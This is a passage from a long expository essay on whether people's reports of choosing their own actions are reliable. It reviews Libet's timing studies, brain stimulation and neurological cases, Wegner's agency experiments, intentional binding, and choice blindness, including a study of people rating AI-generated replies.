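A beep that comes after a decision can't change when the decision was made, so Banks and Isham concluded that people largely work out when they decided from when they seem to have moved. Hakwan Lau and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in 2007, that the reported time of an intention depends partly on what happens in the brain after the movement. They applied a magnetic pulse near the supplementary motor area, either just after a spontaneous movement or 200 milliseconds after it, and people reported that their intention came slightly earlier.

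These shifts are much smaller than the 350 milliseconds between Libet's readiness potential and the reported wish, so they would not explain that gap by themselves. They are stronger evidence against the idea that people simply observe when an inner event occurs. If people would report deciding "about a fifth of a second before" they moved no matter when they actually decided, their reports are almost no evidence of the exact moment. The reports could still be good evidence that they intended to move.

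Other methods of timing intentions give very different results. Instead of using a clock, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett played tones at random times and told people to cancel a movement if they were already thinking about making it. From the pattern of movements that remained, they estimated that people began intending to move 1.42 seconds beforehand, well before the readiness potential began in Libet's unplanned trials. But *Probing for Intentions* points out that a tone may disturb what it is meant to measure. People who hear it have to ask themselves whether they were about to move, and doing so could prompt an intention or make a vague inclination seem like one. A 2025 paper with a similar name, *Probing for intentions: The early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of motor preparation*, argues against the idea that people are noticing the early build-up of brain activity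 itself.

There is also some evidence that reported times track brain activity. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed person with a brain implant that could move the hand by stimulating its muscles. Neurons in the motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the body, became active at about the time when the person reported starting to intend the movement. When the activity came earlier or later, so did the reported intention. The study involved only one person, and neurons elsewhere may have been active earlier. But this correlation is hard to explain if people guess the reported time entirely from the movement.

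### Cancelling a movement

Libet did not think he had disproved free will. His students sometimes felt an urge to move and then let it pass, and he suggested that people can consciously veto a movement in the 150 to 200 milliseconds after they become aware of the urge.

In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested how late people can cancel a movement. People pressed a foot pedal whenever they liked while a light was green. The researchers programmed a computer to detect each person's readiness potential and turn the light red before the press. People won points for pressing on green and lost points for pressing on red, so they had to cancel the movement when the light changed. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, they could do this even after the readiness potential had begun, if the stop signal came at least about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If the signal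 came later, they could not avoid starting to move.

So the start of the readiness potential doesn't make a movement inevitable. At least one researcher who had taken early brain signals as evidence of unconscious decisions cited their own group's experiments showing this among the reasons for changing their mind, in a talk for the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium.

The same result is a problem for Libet's veto. If people become aware of the urge about 200 milliseconds before moving, and can no longer stop after about the same point, they have almost no time to veto the movement. Schurger and others made this objection in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (2021), and added that a readiness potential also precedes decisions to veto. The objection relies on the reported time of the urge, which Banks and Isham gave reasons to distrust. Matsuhashi and Hallett also found a later point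 of no return, about 130 milliseconds before the movement, which would leave more time for a veto. The people in the game stopped in response to a red light, so the experiment does not show that they could stop without an outside reason.

### Whether a conscious decision has to come first

Even if better recordings one day show that your brain settled on the movement half a second before you were aware of it, you could still be the one who raised your finger. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that people do many things intentionally without making a conscious decision first. When he unlocks his office door in the morning, he intends to unlock it and is clearly the one who does it, even though he does this every day and has nothing to decide.

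Mele also objects to how Libet described what he had measured. Libet's team told the students that the experience might be a "wanting", an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", and most students preferred "wanting" or "urge". These are different states, since you can have an urge to laugh at a funeral without intending to laugh. If the readiness potential is connected with an urge, or with something that might lead to one, the decision could come later. In support of this, Mele notes that people who are ready to flex a wrist take roughly 230 milliseconds to do so after a signal. If an intention to move now normally takes about that long to produce a movement, it is more likely to have arisen near Libet's 200 milliseconds before the movement than at 550.

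Libet's students had also made an earlier conscious decision when they agreed to flex their wrists several times in the next few minutes, long before any of the readiness potentials he recorded. *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*, which Mele wrote with Marcel Brass and Ariel Furstenberg, argues that such plans set up the process that later produces each movement. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the students already knew they were going to move and were late only in becoming aware of exactly when.

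This defence would fail if conscious plans never affected what people do. Libet's experiment can't establish that, because every participant had a conscious plan to move. To find out whether the plan mattered, an experimenter would have to compare people who had made one with people who hadn't, as psychologists have done with plans to act at a particular time and place. In the finger case, someone who had not agreed to take part would have had no such plan and would not have raised a finger.

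## Brain stimulation and neurological cases

Recordings of brain activity don't show whether changing that activity would change what a person does or what they say about their action. Experimenters and surgeons can test this by stimulating the brain. If stimulation could make your finger rise while you still said "I chose to", it would be a real version of the imaginary device that lifts fingers without anyone feeling it.

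### Magnetic pulses and the choice of finger

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, an experimenter holds a coil against the scalp, and a brief magnetic pulse makes current flow in the brain underneath. A strong pulse over the motor cortex on one side makes muscles on the other side of the body twitch. A weaker pulse produces no movement, but it might still influence which of two movements a person chooses.

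Ammon and Gandevia (1990), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation can influence the selection of motor programmes*, gave people these weaker pulses while they chose which hand to move. The experimenters used a large round coil centred near the top of the head, and the hand people preferred depended on the direction of the current. According to an often-repeated summary, right-handed people normally chose their right hand 60% of the time, but their left hand 80% of the time when the pulse acted on the right hemisphere.

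*Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task* (Brasil-Neto, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment even more like the finger-raising case. People had to wait for the click of the coil before choosing and extending their left or right index finger. The pulse went to the motor cortex, to the prefrontal area further forward, or into the air away from the head. Pulses to the motor cortex made people more often move the finger opposite the stimulated side, but mainly when they responded within 200 milliseconds. The pulses had no effect on slower choices, and pulses to the prefrontal area had no more effect than pulses into the air.

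The participants were unaware of the bias. Brasil-Neto and colleagues concluded that it is possible to influence how a movement is prepared without disrupting the experience of willing it. But a bias appears only over many trials, and few people would notice that they had moved their right finger 60 times in 100 instead of 50, whatever the reason. It would be more informative to ask people after each movement how free it felt, and to compare their answers with and without a pulse to the motor cortex.

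### Attempts to repeat the result

Mark Hallett, who had worked on the 1992 experiment, later helped to test it again. Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), in *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, pointed out that the earlier team had moved a single coil into place before each pulse, so people knew where the pulse would come, and this could have influenced their choice. Responses faster than 200 milliseconds made up only 7% of the motor cortex trials, too few for a proper analysis. In the 1990 study, some responses came two to five seconds after the pulse, which is very late for a direct effect, and left-handed people showed the opposite bias.

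Sohn and his colleagues tested 11 right-handed people in three experiments. In the first, six people had a coil over each side of the motor cortex and could not tell which would fire. Half of the pulses went into the air. People moved the finger opposite the active coil on 45% of trials with real pulses and 47% of trials with pulses into the air. Among responses within 200 milliseconds, the rate was about 45% in both cases (53 of 119 and 62 of 137). The other two experiments used stronger pulses and a large round coil like the one from 1990. Stimulation had no effect in these either, and the results showed only signs of an ordinary preference for the right hand.

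Hallett's laboratory then tried passing a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp. In *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex*, Thirugnanasambandam, Contreras-Castro and Hallett (2019) analysed data from 10 people and found that the current did not reliably change which index finger people moved. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest effect, and they did not check whether the short bursts of current had changed the excitability of the motor cortex. They suggested that changing the choice may require stimulating areas that plan movements.

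Results from one such area, the parietal cortex towards the back of the head, are mixed. In a 2010 experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, people reached for targets with whichever hand they liked. A pulse to the left parietal cortex raised use of the left hand by 13.5 percent, according to Live Science's *Constant Battle as Brain Pits Right Hand Against Left*. *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex biases human hand choice* (Hirayama, Koga and colleagues, 2021) reports that applying a current also increased left-hand choices among 16 people. But *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Fitzpatrick, Dundon and Valyear, 2022), a study of 20 people with predictions registered in advance, found no effect from rapid bursts of pulses to either side. It notes that Oliveira's pulses had most effect on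 targets that people were about equally likely to reach for with either hand, where the choice comes closest to picking.

Lawson, Spivak and colleagues (2023), in *Alterations in Brain Activity Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation and Their Relation to Decision Making*, also asked people to explain their choices. They gave 17 people five minutes of slow magnetic pulses meant to dampen the motor cortex on one side. People then chose between two nearly identical pictures of things like paper clips, using the left hand for the left picture and the right hand for the right one. After stimulation of the left motor cortex, they chose the left picture 356 times out of 595, compared with 290 after a sham treatment. Stimulation of the right side shifted choices to the right by a similar amount. When explaining their choices, people mentioned colour, size or shape about as often after real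 stimulation as after the sham, and were no more likely to say they weren't sure.

If the stimulation caused the shift, some of those explanations left out a cause that mattered. But the coil's noise came from one side, and Lawson and her colleagues could not rule out that it had influenced people. The pictures were also so alike that people may have had little basis for their explanations even after the sham stimulation.

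The evidence that magnetic pulses affect which finger people choose to move is therefore much weaker than its reputation suggests. Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, still write that experimenters could "reliably" induce people to move one finger or the other. This overstates the original finding, which was a bias in only the fastest responses and which the better-controlled experiment did not reproduce.

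### Stimulation during surgery

Surgeons can produce much larger effects with electrodes placed directly on or in the brain. The brain itself does not feel pain, so a patient can stay awake under local anaesthetic while the surgeon stimulates different places to find out which to spare.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on more than a thousand patients in Montreal. When he made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex, he often asked the patient about it, and by his account the answer was always "I didn't do that. You did." He did not report how many patients he asked. If his account is accurate, these patients could easily distinguish their own movements from the ones he caused. If they had said "I did it" about some other movement, that would have been good evidence that they had made it themselves.

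José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, stimulated a patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that connects the cortex with lower parts of the nervous system. The patient's head turned and the body slowly shifted to one side, as if the patient were looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. Each time, the patient regarded the movement as spontaneous and gave a reason for it, such as looking for slippers, having heard a noise, or feeling restless.

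Delgado was unsure whether this patient was confabulating, though people often cite the case as a clear example. The current may have caused the movement directly, in which case the patient made up the reasons. Or it may have caused a hallucinated noise or a feeling of restlessness, which then led the patient to look around. If so, the patient gave the real reason for looking around but was wrong about, or unaware of, its origin. Like Pereboom's Professor Plum, the patient would then have acted on a desire that someone else had produced.

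Other surgical teams have produced something like the wish to move without any movement. Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, placed electrodes on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres in 13 people with epilepsy. Stimulating the supplementary motor area sometimes gave them an urge to move a body part, or a feeling that it was about to move, and a stronger current at the same place could make it move. Such urges seem uncommon. In a later series of 452 stimulations of the same region, patients reported an urge without a movement only twice.

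In 2009, Michel Desmurget and his colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients before operations for brain tumours. When they stimulated the right parietal cortex, patients felt a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. When they stimulated the left parietal cortex, patients felt a desire to move their lips or talk. When the experimenters raised the current, patients believed they had made these movements, though recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

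Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients' mouths or limbs moved, but they firmly denied having moved. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* describes a patient who bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm. When the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything, he said no. Unlike Penfield's patients, who noticed their movements but said they had not made them, this man did not know he had moved.

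### Alien hands and divided brains

In some neurological conditions, people make movements they do not feel they willed, without any electrical stimulation of the brain. People with alien hand syndrome have a hand that does things they do not mean it to do. The syndrome usually follows damage to the frontal or parietal lobes or to the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. In 1908 Kurt Goldstein described a woman whose left hand seized her by the throat, and someone had to pull it away by force. Other patients have buttoned a shirt with one hand while the other hand unbuttoned it. Patients generally know that the hand is part of their body but deny that they are the ones acting.

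In 2007 Frédéric Assal and colleagues scanned a man with this condition. When his left hand moved against his will, they found activity only in the motor cortex that controls it. When he moved the same hand deliberately, a wider network was also active. Like the reports of Penfield's patients, this suggests that activity in the motor cortex can produce a movement without the feeling of having willed it, though Assal's study covers only one man.

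Damage to the frontal lobes can have almost the reverse effect. The neurologist François Lhermitte put objects in front of patients with this damage, and they used the objects without being asked to. One patient put on three pairs of glasses, one on top of another. When asked why, patients said things like "I thought I had to use them". The objects seem to have triggered the actions, much as the bystander thinks the word "finger" triggered yours. Yet the patients spoke as if they had acted for a reason.

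Patients with a split brain have given even stranger explanations. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy, leaving the hemispheres largely unable to exchange information. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. Each hemisphere also receives visual information from the opposite half of the visual field.

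Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage split-brain patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

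P.S. was right that he had pointed to the shovel, at least if we count both hemispheres as parts of him, but he was wrong about the reason. His speaking hemisphere could see the shovel, the claw and his left hand, and his answer was a sensible guess from that information. He gave it in the same manner as his true explanation for choosing the chicken, so a listener could not have told from his answers which one was a guess.

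### Delusions of control and the comparator model

Some people with schizophrenia believe that somebody or something else controls their movements. One patient, whom C. S. Mellor described in 1970, said that her fingers picked up a pen "but I don't control them". She compared herself to a puppet on cosmic strings. Unlike the movements in alien hand syndrome, these often suit what the patient is trying to do, and this woman may well have wanted the pen.

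Christopher Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert explained such delusions with the comparator model. In the case of your finger, it works as follows:

1. When a command goes to the muscles, a copy of it goes to a system that predicts how the movement will feel.
2. The finger rises, and sensations come back from the skin, muscles and joints.
3. A comparison between the predicted and actual sensations gives the difference between them. If it is small, the sensations seem weaker and the movement feels like your own. If it is large, the movement feels as if something else had caused it.

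The model explains why it is hard to tickle yourself. Blakemore and her colleagues had people use one hand to move a robot that stroked the palm of their other hand. The stroking felt more ticklish when the robot lagged 100 milliseconds behind the hand, and even more ticklish at 200 milliseconds, as expected if the sensations no longer matched the prediction. In another study, patients with delusions of control or hallucinated voices found their own touch about as intense as an experimenter's. Healthy people and patients without these symptoms found their own touch weaker.

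Penfield's patients also fit the model. His electrode moved the hand without the usual command, so there was no prediction and the sensations surprised them. In schizophrenia, the command would be normal but the prediction would be faulty, so patients' own movements would surprise them similarly.

Desmurget's patients are harder to explain. Those who believed they had moved got no sensations from a moving limb, so the mismatch should have been large and they should have felt that they had tried to move and failed. Desmurget's team took the result to mean that awareness of a movement comes largely from the prediction, which the parietal stimulation had produced directly. The Psychologist quotes the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard as saying that it is not yet clear how this parietal experience differs from the urges that come from frontal areas. The man whose arm moved without his noticing is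 also hard to explain, because the unpredicted sensations should have felt as foreign to him as they did to Penfield's patients. The current may have blocked those sensations, but the model would need that as an extra assumption.

A mismatch also doesn't explain why someone believes in cosmic strings. If you stumble, or your dart misses the board, the result differs from your prediction, but you don't conclude that another agent moved you. Beliefs and context also influence how patients, like anyone else, judge who acted. The comparator model therefore explains why a movement feels strange better than it explains how a person accounts for it.

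In other conditions, the distinction between willed and unwilled movement is unclear. *Mark Hallett and the renaissance of functional neurological disorder* recounts that Hallett grouped alien hand and delusions of control with tics and functional movement disorders. People with functional movement disorders have symptoms such as tremor or paralysis that seem to involve the mechanisms of voluntary movement, but they experience these symptoms as involuntary. In 1873 James Paget wrote that such patients say "I cannot" and seem to mean "I will not", but the truth is "I cannot will".

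Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, studied people who were paralysed on one side but denied it. When asked to raise the paralysed arm, some patients with this condition say they have done so while the arm lies still. They resemble the patients who believed, at higher currents, that they had moved, but their condition is lasting.

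### The four combinations

The cases fill every combination of movement and felt authorship:

| | Person feels like the author | Person does not feel like the author |
|---|---|---|
| **Movement occurs** | Ordinary finger-raising; Delgado's patient; Lhermitte's patients; P.S. and the shovel | Penfield's patients; premotor stimulation; alien hand; delusions of control |
| **No movement occurs** | Parietal stimulation at higher currents; some paralysed patients who deny their paralysis | Rest; an urge to move that leads to nothing |

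Some of these placements are debatable. A person with a delusion of control may have intended the movement she disowns, so she could be its author without feeling that she is. The man whose arm moved during premotor stimulation was not the author of the movement and did not feel that he was, so he was mistaken only about whether his arm had moved. Delgado's patient may have been wrong only about what caused the restlessness.

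The table still shows that movement and the feeling of authorship have partly separate causes. If one process always produced both, the cells where only one of them occurs would be empty. One well-documented patient is enough to fill such a cell, so small samples are not a weakness here. *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice* (Filevich, Vanneste and colleagues, 2013) found that, in healthy people, brain activity associated with feeling free was in a different place from the activity usually associated with making a free choice. This gives the claim some further support, though the finding is only a correlation.

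### How often the two come apart

We cannot tell from the same patients how often a healthy person's report is wrong. Delgado described one patient, and a single test could have found the effect even if only 5% of people would respond to the same stimulation as that patient did. The other patients had epilepsy, tumours, strokes or schizophrenia, any of which can change how the brain works. According to Discover, the tumours of six of Desmurget's seven patients were far from the places he stimulated, which makes a distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Patients were also in an operating theatre when a surgeon asked whether they had moved, and this may have influenced what they said.

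As with the imaginary device, how strongly "I did it" supports authorship depends on what else might have caused the movement. The report would be strong evidence that the person, rather than an electrode on the motor cortex, caused it. But if everyone responded like Delgado's patient, the report would be almost no evidence against an electrode in the internal capsule. To estimate how often people might be wrong in everyday life, researchers would need to know how often something moves them in the way that Delgado's electrode did. Surgical cases can't provide that rate, because surgeons place electrodes only where patients need them.

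## Experiments that separate the report from the act

To test how accurately healthy people report their own actions, an experimenter has to control the circumstances. She can secretly have someone else make a movement and see whether people still claim it, or she can leave the movement alone and change only what people think or see around the time they make it. Daniel Wegner and his colleagues ran several such experiments to test a theory about where the feeling of will comes from.

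### Thoughts that seem to cause actions

Imagine looking at the branch of a tree on a windless day. It occurs to you that the branch is about to move, and it does. A little later you have the same thought, and it moves again. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), suggest that you would begin to feel you were moving the branch yourself. They think people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. You have an idea of what your arm will do, the arm does it, and you infer that the idea caused the movement. On their theory, people feel that they willed an action when three conditions hold:

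- priority: a thought about the action came shortly before it;
- consistency: the thought matched what happened;
- exclusivity: nothing else seemed to cause the action.

All three hold when you raise your left index finger. You think of that finger, it goes up, and nobody is touching it. But something else might have caused both the thought and the movement, just as a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and causes a storm. If the bystander is right, the word "finger" may have brought your index finger to mind and started the movement by another route. On Wegner's theory, you would feel that you had willed the movement whether or not the thought caused it.

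The theory also predicts that the feeling will fade if one of the conditions fails. When someone holds a weight on a chain, it often swings as she expects yet seems to move by itself. Wegner and Wheatley attribute this to poor consistency, because moving the hand one way sends the weight the other way and people lose track of what they are doing. A hypnotised person whose arm rises after the hypnotist says "it is rising up" often reports that it rose without her willing it, although she thought of the movement beforehand. They explain this by a failure of exclusivity, because after a series of such suggestions the hypnotist may seem to be the real cause. You also raised your finger because somebody asked you to, but a single ordinary request seldom has this effect.

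In an experiment Wegner ran with Valerie Fuller, students partly disowned actions that were entirely theirs. Each student rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers on top. The student heard easy questions, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States, and had to answer for the other person by sensing tiny movements in that person's muscles. The other person was working for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students still answered 87% of the questions correctly, so the answers must have been their own, but they attributed 37% of the influence on those answers to the other person.

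Even if people infer that they willed an action, the inference may usually be right. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever has not observed the infection, but the fever is still evidence of it. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the three conditions hold when the person's thought did not cause the action, and Wegner's theory does not include an estimate of this frequency.

### Two people moving one cursor

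To test the priority condition, Wegner and Wheatley tried to get people to claim an action that somebody else had performed. The experiment is known as "I Spy", after the picture book they used. Each of 51 students sat opposite an assistant posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved it in slow circles. This moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects, including a swan and a car.

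About every 30 seconds, the student heard music through headphones, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then made a mark on a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". The experimenters converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

The student also heard occasional words, supposedly as a distraction. In four trials the word named an object in the picture, and the assistant steered the cursor to that object and stopped it there. The student heard the word 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before this forced stop, or 1 second after it. In the other trials the assistant let the student choose where to stop.

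Students gave forced stops an average score of 52 and free stops an average score of 56. They scored forced stops higher when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when they heard it 30 seconds beforehand or just afterwards, as the priority condition predicts.

The students might have helped to make the forced stops if hearing "swan" drew them towards the swan. Wegner and Wheatley looked for this effect in the free stops. When the student had heard the name of an object in the picture, the cursor stopped 7.6 centimetres from that object on average. When the word named something that wasn't in the picture, the average distance to an object was 7.8 centimetres. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

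The scores averaged 52 and 56, so they were almost no evidence of who had stopped the cursor. But people who couldn't tell who had made the stop would be expected to mark the middle of the line, so a score near 50 is hardly a confident claim of authorship.

The evidence for the effect of timing is also thin. The assistant could not always reach the right object in time, which left 27 to 40 usable scores for each timing. Only eight students had usable scores for all four timings.

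### What the students may have meant

Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, argues that the students may have understood the question differently from the experimenters. Wegner and Wheatley wanted to know whether students felt their thoughts had caused the stop. The students may instead have been judging how much their own hand had contributed. The student and the assistant both had their fingers on the board throughout, and each had to respond to the other's pushes. The philosopher Sven Walter had made a similar point about shared actions. When the assistant headed for the swan, the student probably went along and could easily have misjudged who was leading.

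The scale adds to the uncertainty because students used it to rate what they had intended rather than what they had caused. Many said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the objects they heard named. A student who was looking for the swan when the cursor stopped on it might say she had partly intended the stop, and she might be right, even though the assistant had stopped the cursor.

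Wegner later described a mistake of his own that has the same ambiguity. He was moving a joystick in a toy shop and thought he was controlling a monkey on the screen, until he realised the machine was only showing a demonstration. He concluded that he had thought he was doing something when he was not. Walter and another philosopher, Timothy O'Connor, replied that he had been doing something, namely moving the joystick, and was wrong only about its effect on the monkey.

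Other critics accept that people can make such mistakes but deny that this shows their intentions don't cause their actions. If a stranger on a train has the same ringtone as you, you may reach for your phone when the stranger's rings, but this doesn't show that your own phone never rings. Similarly, a student who wrongly claims the assistant's stop gives us no reason to think that her intentions have no effect when she acts alone. To show that, an experimenter would have to change people's intentions and find that their actions stayed the same. The I Spy experiment did not include this test. Reimer cites Markus Schlosser, who argues that plenty of evidence shows that the brain processes underlying intentions help cause actions.

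Wegner and Wheatley grant that the real and apparent causes of actions probably correspond some of the time, but they also conclude that the real causes are always unconscious. Their experiment doesn't support this stronger conclusion, because it only tested how people judge a stop that somebody else had made.

### Flashing the outcome in advance

Because the students in I Spy could hear the words, they could also look for the objects. Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005), in *On the inference of personal authorship*, designed a task that avoided this problem, with no second person and with primes that most people would not notice. It worked as follows:

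1. The participant held down a key, which set a grey square racing around a track of eight tiles. The computer's own square raced around in the opposite direction.
2. Both squares vanished, the word "stop" appeared, and the participant pressed another key as quickly as possible.
3. One tile turned black. The experimenters had told participants that it marked where either their own square or the computer's had stopped.
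4. The participant rated who had caused the square to stop there, from 1 ("not at all me") to 10 ("absolutely me").

The program had fixed the position of the black tile in advance, so nobody had any control over it. In some trials, the same tile flashed black for 34 milliseconds just before the word "stop". These flashes raised the ratings in three experiments, with 53, 50 and 44 students. In the third, which was typical, the average rating was 3.95 without a flash and 5.27 with one. In the first, having the explicit goal of stopping on a particular tile raised some students' ratings about as much as the hidden flashes did.

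A flash might have led people to aim for that tile without realising it. In the third experiment, Aarts and colleagues therefore varied the distance between the black tile and the last position of the participant's square. Anyone aiming for the tile would have had to time their press according to that distance, but the flashes did not detectably change when people pressed. The flashes seem to have changed people's judgments without changing their actions.

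The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so the flashes moved the average rating from "probably the computer" to roughly "can't tell", as in I Spy. Since nobody had control in any trial, the experiments don't show how much higher people would have rated a stop they had really caused. Aarts and colleagues also tested for awareness by asking people at the end whether they had noticed anything special, which is a weak test by Newell and Shanks's standards.

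Wegner was an author of both studies. Independent teams have repeatedly failed to reproduce other well-known priming results, so an independent replication would be worth more than a fourth success by the same group. Wenke and her colleagues' experiment with hidden arrows gives some independent support to the general idea that primes can alter the feeling of control. But *From action intentions to action effects* explains their result differently. The hidden arrows made it easier or harder to select a key without making what followed the keypress any more predictable, so people may feel more in control simply because choosing went smoothly.

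### Intentional binding

Because ratings depend on how people understand the question, some researchers use a measure that doesn't mention agency. In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key, which produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and use a clock like Libet's to report when the press or the tone occurred. People judged the press to occur 15 milliseconds later than when no tone followed, and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when they heard it alone. These shifts shortened the perceived interval by about 61 milliseconds, an effect Haggard and his colleagues called intentional binding.

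*The psychology of volition* reports that the effect reversed when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead. The twitch and the tone then seemed further apart than they really were. Many researchers have since treated a shorter apparent interval as a sign that a person feels like the agent.

Moore, Wegner and Haggard (2009), in *Modulating the sense of agency with external cues*, used this measure in a setup much like the finger-raising case. Twenty-five people had their right index finger strapped to a key. In one part of the experiment they pressed the key whenever they felt the urge. In another they relaxed while a motor, or an experimenter pulling a hidden cord, moved the finger down. They heard a high or low tone as a prime before each press and another high or low tone after it, then estimated the interval between the press and the second tone in milliseconds.

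People judged the intervals shorter when they had pressed the key themselves. They also judged them shorter when the tone after the press matched the one before it, and this effect was stronger when somebody or something else had moved their finger. In a second experiment, 24 other people had their finger moved for them every time, and the effect of matching tones depended on hearing the first tone shortly before the movement.

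Moore and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency combines signals from the body's movement commands with clues from outside, and that people rely more on the outside clues when there is no command. If so, each side in the dispute over Wegner's theory may be right about different cases. I Spy and the racing squares left people with few useful signals from their own movements, so a well-timed thought could make a large difference. Someone raising a finger alone has those signals. Knoblich and Repp (2009) similarly find Wegner's account "a bit pessimistic" about whether the brain can accurately tell what a person has caused.

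This conclusion depends on what binding measures. Kong lists studies suggesting that it may reflect causality, predictability or attention rather than specifically whether an action was voluntary. For instance, a twitch from a magnetic pulse is both less voluntary and more surprising than a deliberate press, and the surprise might affect how people judge its timing. Moore's participants also knew when they were supposed to relax and let something else move their finger. Familiarity may well have made the tone seem to come sooner, but it would be odd to say that it made them feel like the agents of those movements.

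Kong adds that binding often doesn't correlate with how much control people say they felt when asked directly. So even if binding measured the immediate feeling of control perfectly, it might poorly predict whether people will say "I chose to".

### Reasons for choosing identical stockings

A person can be right that she made a choice but wrong about why. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study in which people chose among four pairs of stockings in a row. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When explaining their choice, they talked about differences between the stockings, and none of them mentioned position.

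The stockings didn't differ in quality, so quality can't explain why people preferred one pair to another. Position, or something connected with it such as the order in which people looked at the pairs, evidently affected many of the choices. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often explain themselves with common-sense theories. Quality is a sensible reason for choosing stockings, and few shoppers would think to say they chose a pair because it was on the right.

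Nobody mentioned position, including the people it had influenced, so leaving it out of an explanation was no evidence that it had played no part. Similarly, if you explained your choice of finger without mentioning the word "finger", the bystander could not take that as evidence that the word had no influence on you.

The study has critics. It also tests only picking between equivalent options, whereas choosing involves options that differ. Someone who chose thick stockings over thin ones in winter might give the true reason. So a listener would have to know whether the options really differed before deciding how far to trust the explanation.

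### Swapping the choice

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues went further in 2005 by changing what people thought they had chosen. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Then they sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People detected only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they tended to explain, in detail and with confidence, why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

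Wu tested the same idea with written text in a paper that also tests language models. Fifty people, recruited online, each saw 20 pairs of replies by an AI system and chose the better one in each pair, the kind of judgment companies collect to train such systems. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with only one of the two replies, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked for their reasons. On four of these ten pages, the reply was the one the person had rejected, and they couldn't compare it with the other.

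People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. These objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 objected to none of their four swaps.

In one example, a participant chose a reply explaining how the name "morning star" came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

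Clearly invented explanations like this one were less common than the 91% suggests. Wu had language models sort the explanations by which reply they described, then checked the results by hand. Of the 182 explanations that raised no objection, 42 (23%) drew on the swapped text. Another 69 (38%) drew on the reply the person had really chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. The remaining 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to classify. So more people seem to have remembered something of their real choice than invented reasons for the false one. But explanations of the swaps that people let pass were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so neither length nor writing time would help a listener tell them apart.

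Some people probably noticed the swap and said nothing, because nine participants who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. But the likelihood ratio depends on what people reported, and during the task these nine had let the false choice stand as their own.

### How much a claimed choice is worth

When the claim "this is the reply I chose" was false, people failed to object 91% of the time. Wu does not report how often people objected to replies they had chosen, but the acceptance rate for those can't exceed 100%. The likelihood ratio for accepting a reply as one's own choice is therefore at most 1/0.91, or about 1.10.

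Suppose 200 pages display the reply the person chose and 200 display the other one. If people accept all of the first group and 182 of the second, 200 of the 382 replies they accept are ones they chose. Learning that someone accepted a reply would therefore raise the probability that they chose it from 50% to about 52%. In Wu's experiment, six of every ten pages displayed the reply the person had chosen, so the probability would rise from 60% to 62% at most.

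An objection could be much stronger evidence, depending on how often people object by mistake. If they wrongly objected to 1% of their real choices, an objection would be nine times as likely after a swap as after no swap. If the two were equally likely beforehand, an objection would then raise the probability of a swap to 90%. If people wrongly objected to 9% of their real choices, an objection would be no evidence of a swap.

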